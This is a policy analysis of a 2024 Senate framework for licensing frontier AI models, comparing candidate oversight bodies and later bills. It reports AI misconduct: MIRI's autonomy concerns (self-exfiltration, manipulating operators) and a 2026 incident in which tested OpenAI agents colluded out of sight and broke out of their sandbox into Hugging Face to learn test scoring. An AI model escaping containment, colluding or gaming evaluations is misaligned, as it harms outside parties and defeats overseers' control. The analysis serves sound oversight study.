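The mitigation agreement is the most useful part of CFIUS to borrow, because it closely resembles the framework's tiered license. CFIUS's annual report for 2025 lists conditions that would suit a model licensed only for vetted customers, such as limiting access to authorized people, separating computer networks, appointing a security officer approved by the government and undergoing independent audits. At the end of 2025, agencies were monitoring companies' compliance with 234 agreements and conditions, and they had made 40 site visits during the year.

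CFIUS also considers only national security, much as the senators wanted the evaluation to consider only four risks. The law normally requires it to keep even the existence of a filing confidential. Developers who don't want rivals to learn their release plans would welcome that rule, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether officials treated all developers alike.

CFIUS's legal test does not carry over, because it depends on a foreign buyer. Most developers of frontier models are American, so Congress would have had to write a new test based on what a model can do. It would also have had to reverse the burden, because an investor can usually complete a purchase without asking CFIUS, and the government has to find a reason to intervene, whereas the framework would have required a license first.

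A safe harbor would be risky too. In *Response to OSTP "National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information"*, submitted by the think tank Center for a New American Security, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) noted that users may discover new abilities or weaknesses after a model's release. They wanted monitoring to continue after release, as it does for medical products. Openly released weights also cannot be recalled, whereas a President can order a foreign company to sell a business it has bought.

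The membership would have to change as well. The Department of Health and Human Services is an obvious source of advice on biological threats, but it is not a regular member of CFIUS, which consults it as needed. The framework does not specify who would chair or sit on the AI version.

#### Delay and politics

By law, a CFIUS case that uses every stage takes 120 days from the start of the review (45 + 45 + 15 + 15). But in 2025 the committee cleared 67 percent of transactions within the first 30 or 45 days, not counting days when a lapse in government funding had stopped the clock. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) cautions that such figures understate how long companies wait. Companies withdrew and later refiled 25 percent of notices in 2025, up from 18 percent in 2023, and a refiled notice begins a new review. The funding lapses added more than 120 days in total.

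An AI committee would have fewer cases than CFIUS, which handled 347 filings in 2025 alone. That is more than ten times the total number of notable models that Epoch AI projected would exceed the compute threshold by the start of 2027. But each case would probably be harder, since officials would have to test a new and poorly understood product as well as study its owner.

The President's role is a weakness if the decisions are meant to be technical. President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, from buying U.S. Steel. President Trump had CFIUS review the deal again, reversed the order, and accepted an agreement that gives the US government some rights in the company. Whatever the merits of either decision, the outcome depended on who was in office. A committee of cabinet members would bring many kinds of expertise to a model review but would not keep politics out of it.

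### The Department of Commerce

The senators suggested that the Commerce Department could use two of its agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Bureau of Industry and Security. NIST develops measurements, tests and technical standards, which companies mostly adopt by choice, and it has no tradition of enforcement. Executive Order 14110 had already directed it to write guidance on evaluating AI for cyber and biological harms. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

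The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive goods and technology, has the enforcement experience that NIST lacks. When an exporter applies for a license, officials consider the item, the destination, the buyer and the likely use. A company that ships without a required license can face penalties. The framework's release license would have worked similarly.

Commerce also had a head start on the framework's hardware rules. The Bureau controls exports of advanced AI chips, and the executive order required developers and owners of large clusters to report to the department. Fist and colleagues noted in 2023 that regulating advanced models overlaps with controlling the chips that train them. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) makes a similar case for having CAISI decide whether a model is safe to release. He argues that CAISI's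 authority would fit well with the Bureau's and that CAISI could get classified information more easily than private auditors could. The comparison with private auditors does not show that Commerce would do better than Energy, which handles classified information as part of its main work.

Congress would still have had to give Commerce power over releases inside the United States. Export law is a poor substitute. In June 2026, the department used it to require a license for any foreign person to use two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both off for everyone. Public access to one returned after 18 days. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, doubts that export law clearly covers a foreigner who uses a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the country. He concludes that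 Congress needs to create both a body that can evaluate models and a legal power to act on its findings, because neither is enough alone.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) asks for an office in Commerce that could impose civil penalties for administrative violations. The office would refer companies to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for deliberate crimes or false statements. The advocacy group also wants companies to report security incidents whether or not they have released the model involved. The framework did not include this requirement, so the oversight entity could have missed a theft during development.

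Money was the more immediate problem. Sexton puts CAISI's 2026 budget at $15 million, and Rasser counts about 30 staff. Rasser cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a properly equipped center would cost about $84 million a year, and Sexton asks for at least $100 million. On those figures, Commerce would have needed roughly six times CAISI's 2026 budget to review frontier models thoroughly. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, was only months old when the senators wrote. Despite its small size, it has since completed more than 40 evaluations and learned how to test models.

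Commerce is also exposed to political pressure. The Secretary of Commerce can dismiss CAISI's leaders at will, and the President can do the same to the Secretary. Rasser notes that the center's mission has changed with the administration. Sexton warns that any administration with direct authority over releases could use it for reasons other than safety. He also worries about speed, because developers release frontier models every few months while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Congress could address that with a firm deadline, but the deadline would help little without enough staff to meet it.

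### The Department of Energy

The senators' reasons for considering the Department of Energy were its expertise in high-performance computing, its national laboratories, and its long experience with restricted data and other national security secrets. Restricted data is a legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. The department's laboratories, including Argonne, where Rick Stevens worked, work on nuclear weapons, run some of the country's fastest supercomputers, and do research in chemistry and biology.

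The Department of Energy's advantage is greatest for nuclear risks. If a model describes part of a bomb design in convincing detail, an evaluator without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether the description is correct, and publishing the right answer would be dangerous. Scientists at a weapons laboratory could check it. Executive Order 14110 told the department to develop tools for assessing whether AI outputs could lead to nuclear, biological, chemical, cyber and related threats. Fist and colleagues also cited the department's experience with scientific advances that affect national security.

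The Department of Energy's computers could also help. An oversight entity would need a secure place to run its own tests on a large model, including tests of how easily further training would remove the model's safeguards. Energy has secure sites and large machines, though other research projects already use time on those machines.

The Department of Energy has much less experience in deciding whether private companies may release commercial products. Even for civilian nuclear reactors, a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, issues the licenses. Congress created that commission in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The nuclear case suggests that Energy could face a similar conflict with AI, because its laboratories develop the technology and work with the companies that sell it. The department would certainly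 have needed new lawyers, inspectors and application procedures to run a licensing system, though its experts could test models long before that system was ready.

Secrecy could also cause trouble. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) argues that evaluations will soon produce findings that are themselves national security secrets, and that secrecy tends to spread unless someone defines its limits early. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI advisor. Their paper discusses a different design, an industry-funded body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, but its concern about secrecy applies here too. It suggests unclassified ratings for the public, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for those with clearance. Under such rules, the Department of Energy could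 explain a refusal to the developer without publishing dangerous details.

Romney and his colleagues chose the Department of Commerce. When Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject with a bill in 2025, they chose the Department of Energy, so senators with similar worries disagreed about which department's expertise mattered most.

### A new agency

The senators argued for a new agency on the grounds that frontier models pose new risks that "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions". Fist and colleagues had made the case in more detail nine months earlier. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and give advice on chemistry, so regulators from each field would end up overseeing the same company and the same training run. A single agency would have clear responsibility and could gather enough technical staff to keep up. Fist and colleagues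 wanted it to license the release of frontier models and, ideally, their development too, because a finished model can leak or be stolen before release.

A new agency could also have some protection from the White House. ControlAI proposes a panel of commissioners with staggered terms, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, with membership divided nearly equally between the parties. Rasser wants fixed terms, protected funding, written findings and court review. He also wants rules on conflicts of interest and limits on moving directly between the agency and the industry. These last two would matter especially here because the agency would regulate only a handful of companies and recruit from the same small pool of specialists, so its staff could easily come to share the companies' outlook.

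To the objection that companies would capture such an agency, Rasser replies that they can already influence the government informally. The June 2026 order came after Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary that there was a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's models. A formal review would have required someone independent to check that claim. His argument is persuasive as a case for having a formal process, but it does not show that a new agency would resist the industry better than Commerce or Energy would under the same rules.

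A new independent agency would be slow to start because it would need leaders, offices, secure computers, pay systems and cleared staff before it could evaluate anything. The senators' December bill allowed 180 days to set up an office even inside an existing department, and a year to write the rules. If Congress had passed such a law on the day the senators sent their letter, those rules would have been due in April 2025, two months after the release of Grok-3, which exceeded the compute threshold. A new agency would probably have taken longer.

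Congress could shorten the wait by moving existing staff. Rasser would build his agency around CAISI, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding CAISI into a stronger national center while keeping it within NIST. The choice between Commerce and a new agency is therefore partly about timing, because an office can start inside a department and become independent later. It is unclear whether Congress would take that second step, since the department would have to give up the staff and the budget.

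### The staff that every option needed

The senators wanted whichever body held the powers to have both skilled AI scientists and engineers and experts in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security. The security experts "could be detailed from relevant federal entities", meaning they would work for the body temporarily and then normally return to their own agencies.

Staff detailed from other agencies would let the oversight entity start with people who already had clearances and knew the relevant threats. The nuclear specialists might come from Energy and the cyber specialists from the National Security Agency. The choice of home agency would then matter less, since Commerce could borrow weapons expertise and Energy could borrow people who understood export licensing. But borrowed staff leave, and an entity made up mainly of them could lose knowledge of how it had judged earlier models.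 The lending agencies may also keep their best people.

AI engineers would be harder to find. Nguyen and colleagues say the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that these people increasingly work in private companies. They recommend scholarships in return for public service, stable careers, and rules that keep evaluators from treating the job as a route into the companies they evaluate. Rasser recommends exemptions from normal federal pay scales. An AI committee could not have waited as long for an in-house technical office as CFIUS did. CFIUS already has special hiring authority, but Treasury did not set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to support its reviews until 2025, fifty years after the committee began.

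The number of engineers the oversight entity needed would depend on who ran the tests. The framework said that developers "would undergo evaluation" but did not specify whether officials would do the testing or check results that a company had submitted. MIRI, which took no side among the four options, wanted the oversight entity or another suitable outside organization to audit both safety and security. If outside organizations ran the tests, a small licensing office might be enough. If officials ran them, the entity would need its own engineers and a great deal of computing power, and that need favors NIST or the national laboratories over a committee.

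### Comparing the four options

The entries below are inferences from the evidence above. They assume that Congress would have granted the new licensing power in every case.

| | CFIUS-style body | Commerce | Energy | New agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Broad, but spread across departments | Strong on standards, AI testing and chips; would borrow weapons experts | Strong on nuclear science and computing, with some biology and chemistry | None at first; could become the most specialized |
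| Independence | Low if the President decides | Low, since the Secretary answers to the President | Low for the same reason, with a further conflict over its own AI work | Potentially high, with fixed terms and protected funding |
| Speed | Up to 120 days on the CFIUS timetable, or longer after refiling | Probably the quickest to start; reviews depend on funding | Quick to start testing, slower to start licensing | Slowest to start; could be quick once it has staff |
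| Enforcement power | Conditions, monitoring and penalties, with the President's block as a last resort | Experienced in export cases; would need power over domestic releases | Little experience with commercial software | Only what Congress grants, with no habits to build on |
| Classified information | Routine, with intelligence agencies involved | Workable, but less central to NIST's work | Strongest, especially for nuclear secrets | Would need secure sites and cleared staff |

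For a law that had to work within a year or two, Commerce looks like the most practical choice, because it already combined testing with licensing and was collecting reports from developers. Energy would have been better at the nuclear part of the evaluation and could have done that part for Commerce. The main reason to prefer a new agency is distrust of presidential control, which looks like a stronger reason after the events of June 2026 than it did in 2024. CFIUS is more useful as a source of procedures than as a model for the institution, because its conditions and monitoring would work in any of the other three.

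The sponsors' final choice was close to that combination. The December bill put the Safety Review Office in Commerce and had eight other federal bodies lend it staff. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, describes the planned evaluations as "similar to CFIUS". None of the five senators explained there why they preferred Commerce to Energy or a new agency, and the bill's findings give no reason either. Reed came closest, saying that an office in Commerce would help the country keep pace with technology and support innovation, but Energy's supporters could have said the same of their department.

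## Responses to the framework in 2024

In an announcement from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, the four senators gave the public a month, until 17 May 2024, to send comments to an email address in Romney's office. They do not appear to have published what they received. Federal agencies normally post comments on proposed rules online, but senators have no duty to do so. Only one submission seems to be public, a five-page letter from MIRI that included the comments on the compute threshold and fine-tuning discussed earlier. MIRI posted a summary of the letter, titled *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024).

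When the senators introduced their bill in December, Moran said it followed feedback from the technology industry, the government and others, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan. Without the text of that feedback, outsiders cannot tell which companies replied or whether their comments led to the changes in the bill.

No frontier developer, trade association, free-market institute or biosecurity group seems to have published its own response to the framework. The lack of responses from biosecurity groups is the most surprising, because the senators listed biological weapons first. These groups were busy with other work. For example, between February and April 2024, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security responded to NIST on the AI executive order, to another Commerce agency on models with public weights, and to a national commission on biotechnology. Those bodies had formal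 projects under way, while the framework was a two-page document with no bill number. The lack of a response is therefore poor evidence of what any group thought of the framework.

### Comments in the press

Three people commented on the framework in *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, an April 2024 article on the payments and technology news site PYMNTS. Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University's Center for Global Affairs, raised the most detailed objections. He expected the hardest task to be defining which kinds and uses of AI the plan covered. The framework had already partly defined these with its compute threshold and list of dangerous fields, so his objection applies better to AI regulation in general.

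Reese's argument about institutions was stronger. He pointed out that Commerce and NIST are not oversight agencies and that Congress would have to pass a law to change their powers. He called a new agency "an extreme step" that would add a layer of approval before the military and the intelligence agencies could use AI. The framework has no exemption for government use, and the senators did not say whether supplying a model only to the Pentagon would count as releasing it. Reese preferred to have the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction oversee AI's links to weapons. Its staff would know about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but would need help with cyberattacks.

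Jon Clay of the cybersecurity company Trend Micro opposed oversight that slows technology down, except where the technology poses "a material threat to humanity or U.S. critical infrastructure". That exception is close to the framework's scope. Clay also warned that the United States should not restrict its own development because other countries would continue theirs. A license to release a model would slow development less than a license to train one, since a company could keep improving its model while it waited for a decision, though the delay would still cost it money.

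Daniel Christman, co-founder of the AI security firm Cranium, was the most favorable of the three. He said that people could easily get past the safeguards on widely available chatbots, and he wanted strict and adaptable rules. His company has a commercial interest in strict rules, but the classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supports his claim that the safeguards are weak.

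### MIRI and loss of control

MIRI welcomed the framework as "an excellent first step" but objected to its assumption that the danger comes from people who misuse a model. MIRI argued that a capable enough model could cause a catastrophe even if its user was well-informed and meant no harm. Developers understand little about how their models work inside, including what goals a model may have acquired in training. They therefore cannot reliably predict what a general-purpose model will do in an unfamiliar situation. MIRI gave the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023, although Microsoft had neither intended nor expected this. MIRI acknowledged that the harm was minor but worried that similar failures would do far more damage once models were more capable and could act with less supervision.

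MIRI called this danger "model autonomy" and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily committed to testing for it. It said such tests look for behavior such as launching a cyberattack to get more resources or information, copying the model's own weights out of the company's systems ("self-exfiltration"), and manipulating the model's human operators. MIRI claimed more broadly that systems far better than people at most mental work could escape human control altogether. It gave little argument for this in the letter and left a proper explanation for elsewhere.

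The difference between misuse and autonomy affects when the government should step in. For misuse, it makes sense to check safeguards shortly before release, because outsiders cannot misuse a model they cannot access, as long as nobody steals it first. A model that acts on its own could do damage during training, or while the company's employees are testing or using it. MIRI therefore asked for evaluations throughout development as well as before release. It also wanted cybersecurity standards that would prevent a model's escape as well as its theft, and a legal requirement for external audits of safety and security, because companies should not be "grading their own homework".

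MIRI acknowledged that the new evaluations would be hard. To test for misuse, experts list the most dangerous actions, and testers then see whether the model can carry them out, either alone or with a person who lacks the skills. Tests for autonomy have no such list, because the evaluator has to find out everything the model can do. Both kinds of test also depend on "capability elicitation", or getting a model to show its full abilities. A model that fails a task may be incapable of it, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. MIRI said nobody knew how to measure whether elicitation had succeeded. It expected significant new research to be necessary and saw this as a reason to start early.

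The letter does not explain what should happen if a model fails an evaluation during training. Under the framework, the oversight entity could only note the result and wait for the company to apply for a license. For MIRI's proposal to have much effect, Congress would also have had to let officials order a pause or tighter containment.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 closely resembled MIRI's example of a cyberattack to get information. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by the legal research institute LawAI, lists the incident among several cases of unreleased models breaking out of their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them.

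METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

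The framework's license would not have applied, because it covers release and the model was being tested inside the company. Two of the framework's other duties begin earlier and might have applied. Developers would have had to build in safeguards against cyber threats during development, and the framework does not say that the attacker must be human. An official could have argued that a model that hacks an outside company on its own initiative lacks those safeguards. OpenAI could have replied that the senators consistently wrote about terrorists, foreign adversaries and other bad actors, and that testing hacking ability requires a model that will hack. Both readings are plausible, so the duty would have been hard to enforce without clearer wording.

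The framework would also have required developers to meet cybersecurity standards, but their stated purpose was to prevent leaks and theft, and nobody stole a model from OpenAI in this case. A network that makes it hard for a thief to copy the weights can also make it hard for an agent to reach the internet. MIRI had predicted that security against theft would help with autonomy too, at least at first. The standards' effect on agents would have depended largely on whether they covered the places where a company tests its models as well as the servers where it stores them.

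The incident supports MIRI's diagnosis better than it supports some of its remedies. MIRI wanted more evaluations, and the break-in happened during one. A realistic hacking test gives a model both the tools and a reason to attack something, so more testing without better containment would create more opportunities for escape. MIRI's recommendation for cybersecurity standards designed for autonomous models fits the case best. External security audits might also have found the weakness in advance, though this is speculative.

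Detection was also slow. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The framework did not require developers to report incidents.

None of this comes close to the catastrophe MIRI fears most. The agents were trying to work out how a test was scored, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. But they harmed an outside company with no malicious user involved, and a law that requires checks on models only at release would not have caught it.

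### The case for a narrow scope

The senators did not explain in their letter why they left out the risk of loss of control, but there are several good reasons to start with misuse.

The most practical reason is MIRI's own point about measurement. A license needs a test that a company can pass or fail. In 2024, evaluators could at least compare people who had a chatbot with people who did not, as RAND had done, but they had no comparable way to show that a model would stay under control in every situation. If a license had required such proof, officials would have had to refuse every application or accept weak evidence, which could create what MIRI called "an illusion of safety".

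The government already employed experts on all four listed risks, but few federal officials had comparable experience with uncontrollable AI. A short list would also have limited officials' discretion. A company can prepare for questions about four kinds of weapon much more easily than for an open-ended inquiry into what its model might do.

A senator could support a bill against bioterrorism without believing that AI might escape human control. This mattered politically because experts disagreed sharply about that larger danger. Clay told PYMNTS that "Skynet isn't a reality at this time", referring to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, and he thought the main threat was criminals using AI for phishing, deepfakes and misinformation.

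Some of the work would also have served both purposes, because measuring how well a model can hack reveals something about what it could do both under a criminal's direction and on its own. The safeguards overlap less, since checking customers' identities and blocking dangerous requests would do nothing about agents that are being tested internally and that no customer has used.

In April 2024 these were strong reasons to leave loss of control out of the licensing conditions, but weaker reasons to leave it out of the cybersecurity standards. A company can isolate a test network and monitor what leaves it even if it lacks a complete theory of the model's behavior. The senators could have required those measures without asking anyone to prove that a model was controllable.

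### Opposition to licensing in general

The best-documented industry objections from 2024 are to licensing in general and do not mention the framework. In June 2024, Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, reported IBM's objections in *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, had told one of Schumer's briefings that she did not think AI was an existential risk and that the country did not need a government licensing regime. Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, repeated her position to reporters before as many as 100 IBM executives went to Washington to meet lawmakers.

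Padilla instead proposed making developers and users of AI legally liable for the harm they caused, without requiring anyone to get permission in advance. This has advantages for ordinary products. Courts look at harm that has already happened, companies have a reason to be careful, and no official has to predict what a new model will do.

Liability works less well for the harms the senators had in mind. The victims of an engineered pandemic could claim far more than any AI company could pay, and they would first have to show that the company's model had made a difference to an attack someone else committed. Compensation also comes after the event. In the same article, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued that waiting for concrete harm before regulating frontier AI would almost certainly mean acting too late. The framework does not mention liability, but a law could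 combine it with licensing, since a license need not protect a company from being sued.

#### Open release

IBM also defended open-source AI. Padilla argued that when developers around the world can see how a model works and what data went into it, they can find dangers better than a single company checking its own product. He and his colleague Daniela Combe compared open-source AI to Linux, the open-source operating system that runs on IBM's mainframes, and contrasted it with the closed systems of OpenAI and Microsoft.

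The comparison with Linux is only partly apt. A programmer who finds a flaw in Linux can read the faulty code, fix it and send the fix to everyone. Model weights are billions of numbers that even their developers cannot read that way, and someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer version. But IBM is right that outside researchers find problems that a developer misses, and access to the weights lets them run tests that a company might not allow on its own servers. MIRI also wanted outside scrutiny, but by auditors, who can examine a model without making it public.

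The framework restricted open release less than IBM's general argument might imply, since its lowest tier allowed it. The conflict would have been over future open models that were large enough to need a license and that evaluators considered risky, and supporters of open source would have lost it.

Companies on both sides had commercial interests. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. OpenAI sold access to closed models, so a license that favored them would have benefited it. IBM, which backed open models, had the opposite interest, and it spent $5.6 million that year lobbying Congress on AI and other issues. These interests are a reason to check each company's claims, but they do not show that either was wrong.

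#### New entrants and experimentation

Licensing can also put new entrants at a disadvantage. Getting a license takes months and involves fixed costs for lawyers and testing, which a large company can spread over more sales. Few start-ups could have afforded to reach the framework's threshold, but licensing could have affected many more indirectly, because start-ups often build products on models that larger companies give away. If the best open models could not get an open license, those start-ups would have to pay for access or use weaker models.

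*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 preprint by 24 scholars, supported licenses for sufficiently dangerous models and proposed subsidies to help small organizations comply. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared that proposal with the senators' framework and three others. They found the framework "much shorter and less specific" than the rest, and it did not include subsidies. Subsidies would help a small developer that needed a license, but not a start-up that had lost access to someone else's open model.

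A broader objection is that governments should regulate how people use AI, not the models themselves. Supporters of this view want developers to be free to experiment without burdensome licenses and technical standards, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). For uses such as hiring or lending, a regulator can monitor the employer or the bank. But terrorists would hide their use of AI, so for weapons the developer may be the only party a regulator can reach before an attack.

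Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves would regulate large AI developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or uses. Rules on how a company runs its laboratory can apply throughout a model's development, including when nobody is planning a release, an advantage that the July 2026 incident makes clearer.

#### Voluntary standards

That spring the Senate was also considering a milder alternative, the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), which would have set up voluntary standards and facilities for testing AI systems. On 30 April, two weeks after the senators published their framework, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, called the bill "a refreshing example" of how to steer AI.

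The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for rules against catastrophic risks, replied in its *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* that if companies are free to ignore best practices, some will cut corners to get to market first. Voluntary standards can still be useful groundwork, since an oversight entity would need agreed tests before it could judge anyone's safeguards. But voluntary standards would not have let the government restrict a model that failed those tests.

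### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

The four senators had written to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which published its plan on 15 May, two days before the senators' deadline for comments. MIRI's letter, sent on the day of the deadline, came too late to influence the plan, but the working group had already had the framework for four weeks.

The 31-page roadmap is mainly about investment. Its best-known figure is a target of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense. Extreme risks appear early, when the working group lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that brought its members together. The roadmap supports money for several things that the framework would have needed:

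- testing facilities at NIST, including the AI Safety Institute
- testbeds and model evaluation tools at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons
- work by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse
- safeguards against dangerous synthetic materials and pathogens

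The working group accepted much of the senators' concern about weapons and offered to fund research on it, but it did not propose a release license or an oversight entity. It asked committees to consider case-by-case requirements, such as testing, for high-risk uses of AI, and to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. It said its role was to complement the committees, because AI does not fit within the jurisdiction of any one of them. The four senators' proposal would therefore have to go through a committee like any other bill.

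Groups that wanted stronger rules disagreed about the Senate's AI roadmap. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) applauded it as an important step forward. Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, complained in the center's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that "the roadmap has no destination". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, feared that leaving the details to committees would delay legislation until it was too late. It asked Congress for assessments before deployment, audits and licenses for the most advanced general-purpose systems, which is close to what the four senators had proposed.

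The technology industry had fewer complaints. *Framework offers regulatory approach, pushes committees to develop detailed policy*, from the industry coalition Chamber of Progress, called the roadmap "a strong start" and contrasted it with state bills that the coalition was fighting in Colorado and California. The "framework" in the title refers to the roadmap, not the senators' proposal.

Romney was less satisfied. In June he told Roll Call that the United States had taken no regulatory action to restrict uses of AI that could have existential or other serious consequences, and that he and his colleagues wanted to see some. The newspaper wrote that the roadmap had "largely sidestepped" existential risk, mentioning it only once, in a remark that some participants in one briefing were very worried about severe harm while others were more optimistic. Roll Call missed the doomsday scenarios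 in the roadmap's introduction, but its judgment is fair about binding rules.

The House was no closer to a decision. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chaired its AI task force, told Roll Call that he and his colleagues were still gathering data on how to stop AI from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Romney thought his proposal was unlikely to become law that year "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election.

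The framework attracted little further public debate before December. That summer, the industry focused mostly on the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September.

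## The December 2024 bill and how it differed from the framework

In the December bill, the senators settled many questions their framework had left open. They chose the body that would hold the oversight powers, set deadlines, wrote an appeals process and added penalties. They also dropped the release license. Under the text published by the U.S. Senate, a developer would test a frontier model, send the results to the Department of Commerce, and be free to release the model unless an official prohibited it.

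The senators also presented the plan differently. In an April statement from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, Romney spoke of enormous risks to national security "and our humanity at large". In the December version, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, the sentence ends at national security. Reed dropped his April mention of "ethical issues" and his remark that "we can't wait to act". Romney now hoped to start a discussion about what "Congress and the incoming administration" should do. Donald Trump had won the presidential election six weeks earlier, and the bill's title, about preserving American dominance, was probably meant to appeal to his administration. The senators do not seem to have changed their minds about the danger, because the bill's findings repeat several sentences of their April letter almost word for word.

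### The Safety Review Office

The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. An Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would lead it. The Under Secretary would need experience in national security but not in AI. The staff would have to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The list oddly omits chemistry, even though the bill addresses chemical weapons, but the Under Secretary could add other fields.

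Eight federal bodies would each have to lend the Office at least one employee for at least a year:

- the Department of Energy
- the Department of Homeland Security
- the Department of Health and Human Services
- the Bureau of Industry and Security
- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- the National Nuclear Security Administration
- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency
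- the National Security Agency

The President could add more agencies. The eight overlap, since the nuclear agency is part of the Department of Energy, the cybersecurity agency is part of Homeland Security, and two of the others already belong to Commerce. Eight borrowed employees would satisfy the rule. Their home agencies would have no vote on any model, and the Under Secretary would decide how far to involve them in each review.

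The Under Secretary could fill up to 50 posts outside the normal civil-service rules on hiring, pay and dismissal. This cap would not apply to the Office's other staff. The exemption would help the Office compete with AI companies for engineers, but would also make those engineers easier to fire.

The bill would have authorized $50 million for the Office. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress would have had to provide the money in a separate law. The bill does not specify a fiscal year, so the $50 million could be an annual amount or a total. Even $50 million a year would be less than the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress later estimated a properly equipped testing center would cost.

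The timetable was also tight. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have had to design the evaluation and its scoring rules, write standards for vetting customers and for red-teaming, set up the reporting procedures, and issue regulations. If Commerce took all 180 days to open the Office, 185 days would remain for this work, and the Senate might take some of them to confirm the Under Secretary. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would set the cybersecurity standards, which had no deadline.

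The Office would report to Congress every year on how many models it had reviewed and with what results. It would also study unforeseen risks from advanced AI, first within three years and then at least every two years. The studies could cover any danger, including loss of control, which would be outside the Office's powers over developers.

### How a review would work

The Under Secretary would design the evaluation, in coordination with the eight partner bodies, and developers would carry it out themselves. The sponsors called it a "take-home test". It would have to test whether a model can produce outputs that raise the chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk above a baseline. It would also have to allow officials to assess the types of training data and the model's weights. The Under Secretary could not require developers to use it to test for any other risk.

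The imaginary company from the earlier example has just finished training a model slightly above the compute threshold. It runs the evaluation and sends the Under Secretary its findings and written notice that it plans to deploy the model. The Under Secretary can then choose whether to open a review. In a review, officials would score the findings with standardized rubrics, decide whether the company had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs, and check that it had met the bill's other requirements.

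Officials could ask for any further "materials" they thought necessary. It is unclear whether these include access to the model, which officials would need to repeat the company's tests. The bill does not require an outside audit, so the main evidence about a model would come from the company that wanted to sell it. MIRI had warned against this in its comments on the framework. The arrangement suited a small budget, because reading test results takes far fewer people and computers than producing them.

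If the review found risks to national security that the company had not sufficiently mitigated, the Under Secretary could prohibit deployment. The company would get an explanation and, where appropriate, technical feedback. The power would be discretionary at this stage too, so the Under Secretary could conclude that a model was dangerous and still allow its release.

#### Baseline risk

The bill defines baseline risk as a person's ability to create one of the five kinds of threat "without access to a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". This partly fills the largest gap in the framework, which had no measure of how dangerous a model was. Under this definition, a chatbot that repeats information available in libraries may produce alarming text without raising anyone's ability above the baseline.

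RAND's experiment had the same structure, with its internet-only teams as the baseline. The bill's baseline is different because of the word "covered". A person without a covered model could still use any model below the compute threshold, so the control group in a test could have a chatbot, possibly a very good one. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 probably falls below the threshold, in which case its help would count as part of the baseline. As developers learned to train stronger models with less computation, the baseline would rise, and it would be easier for a large model to pass.

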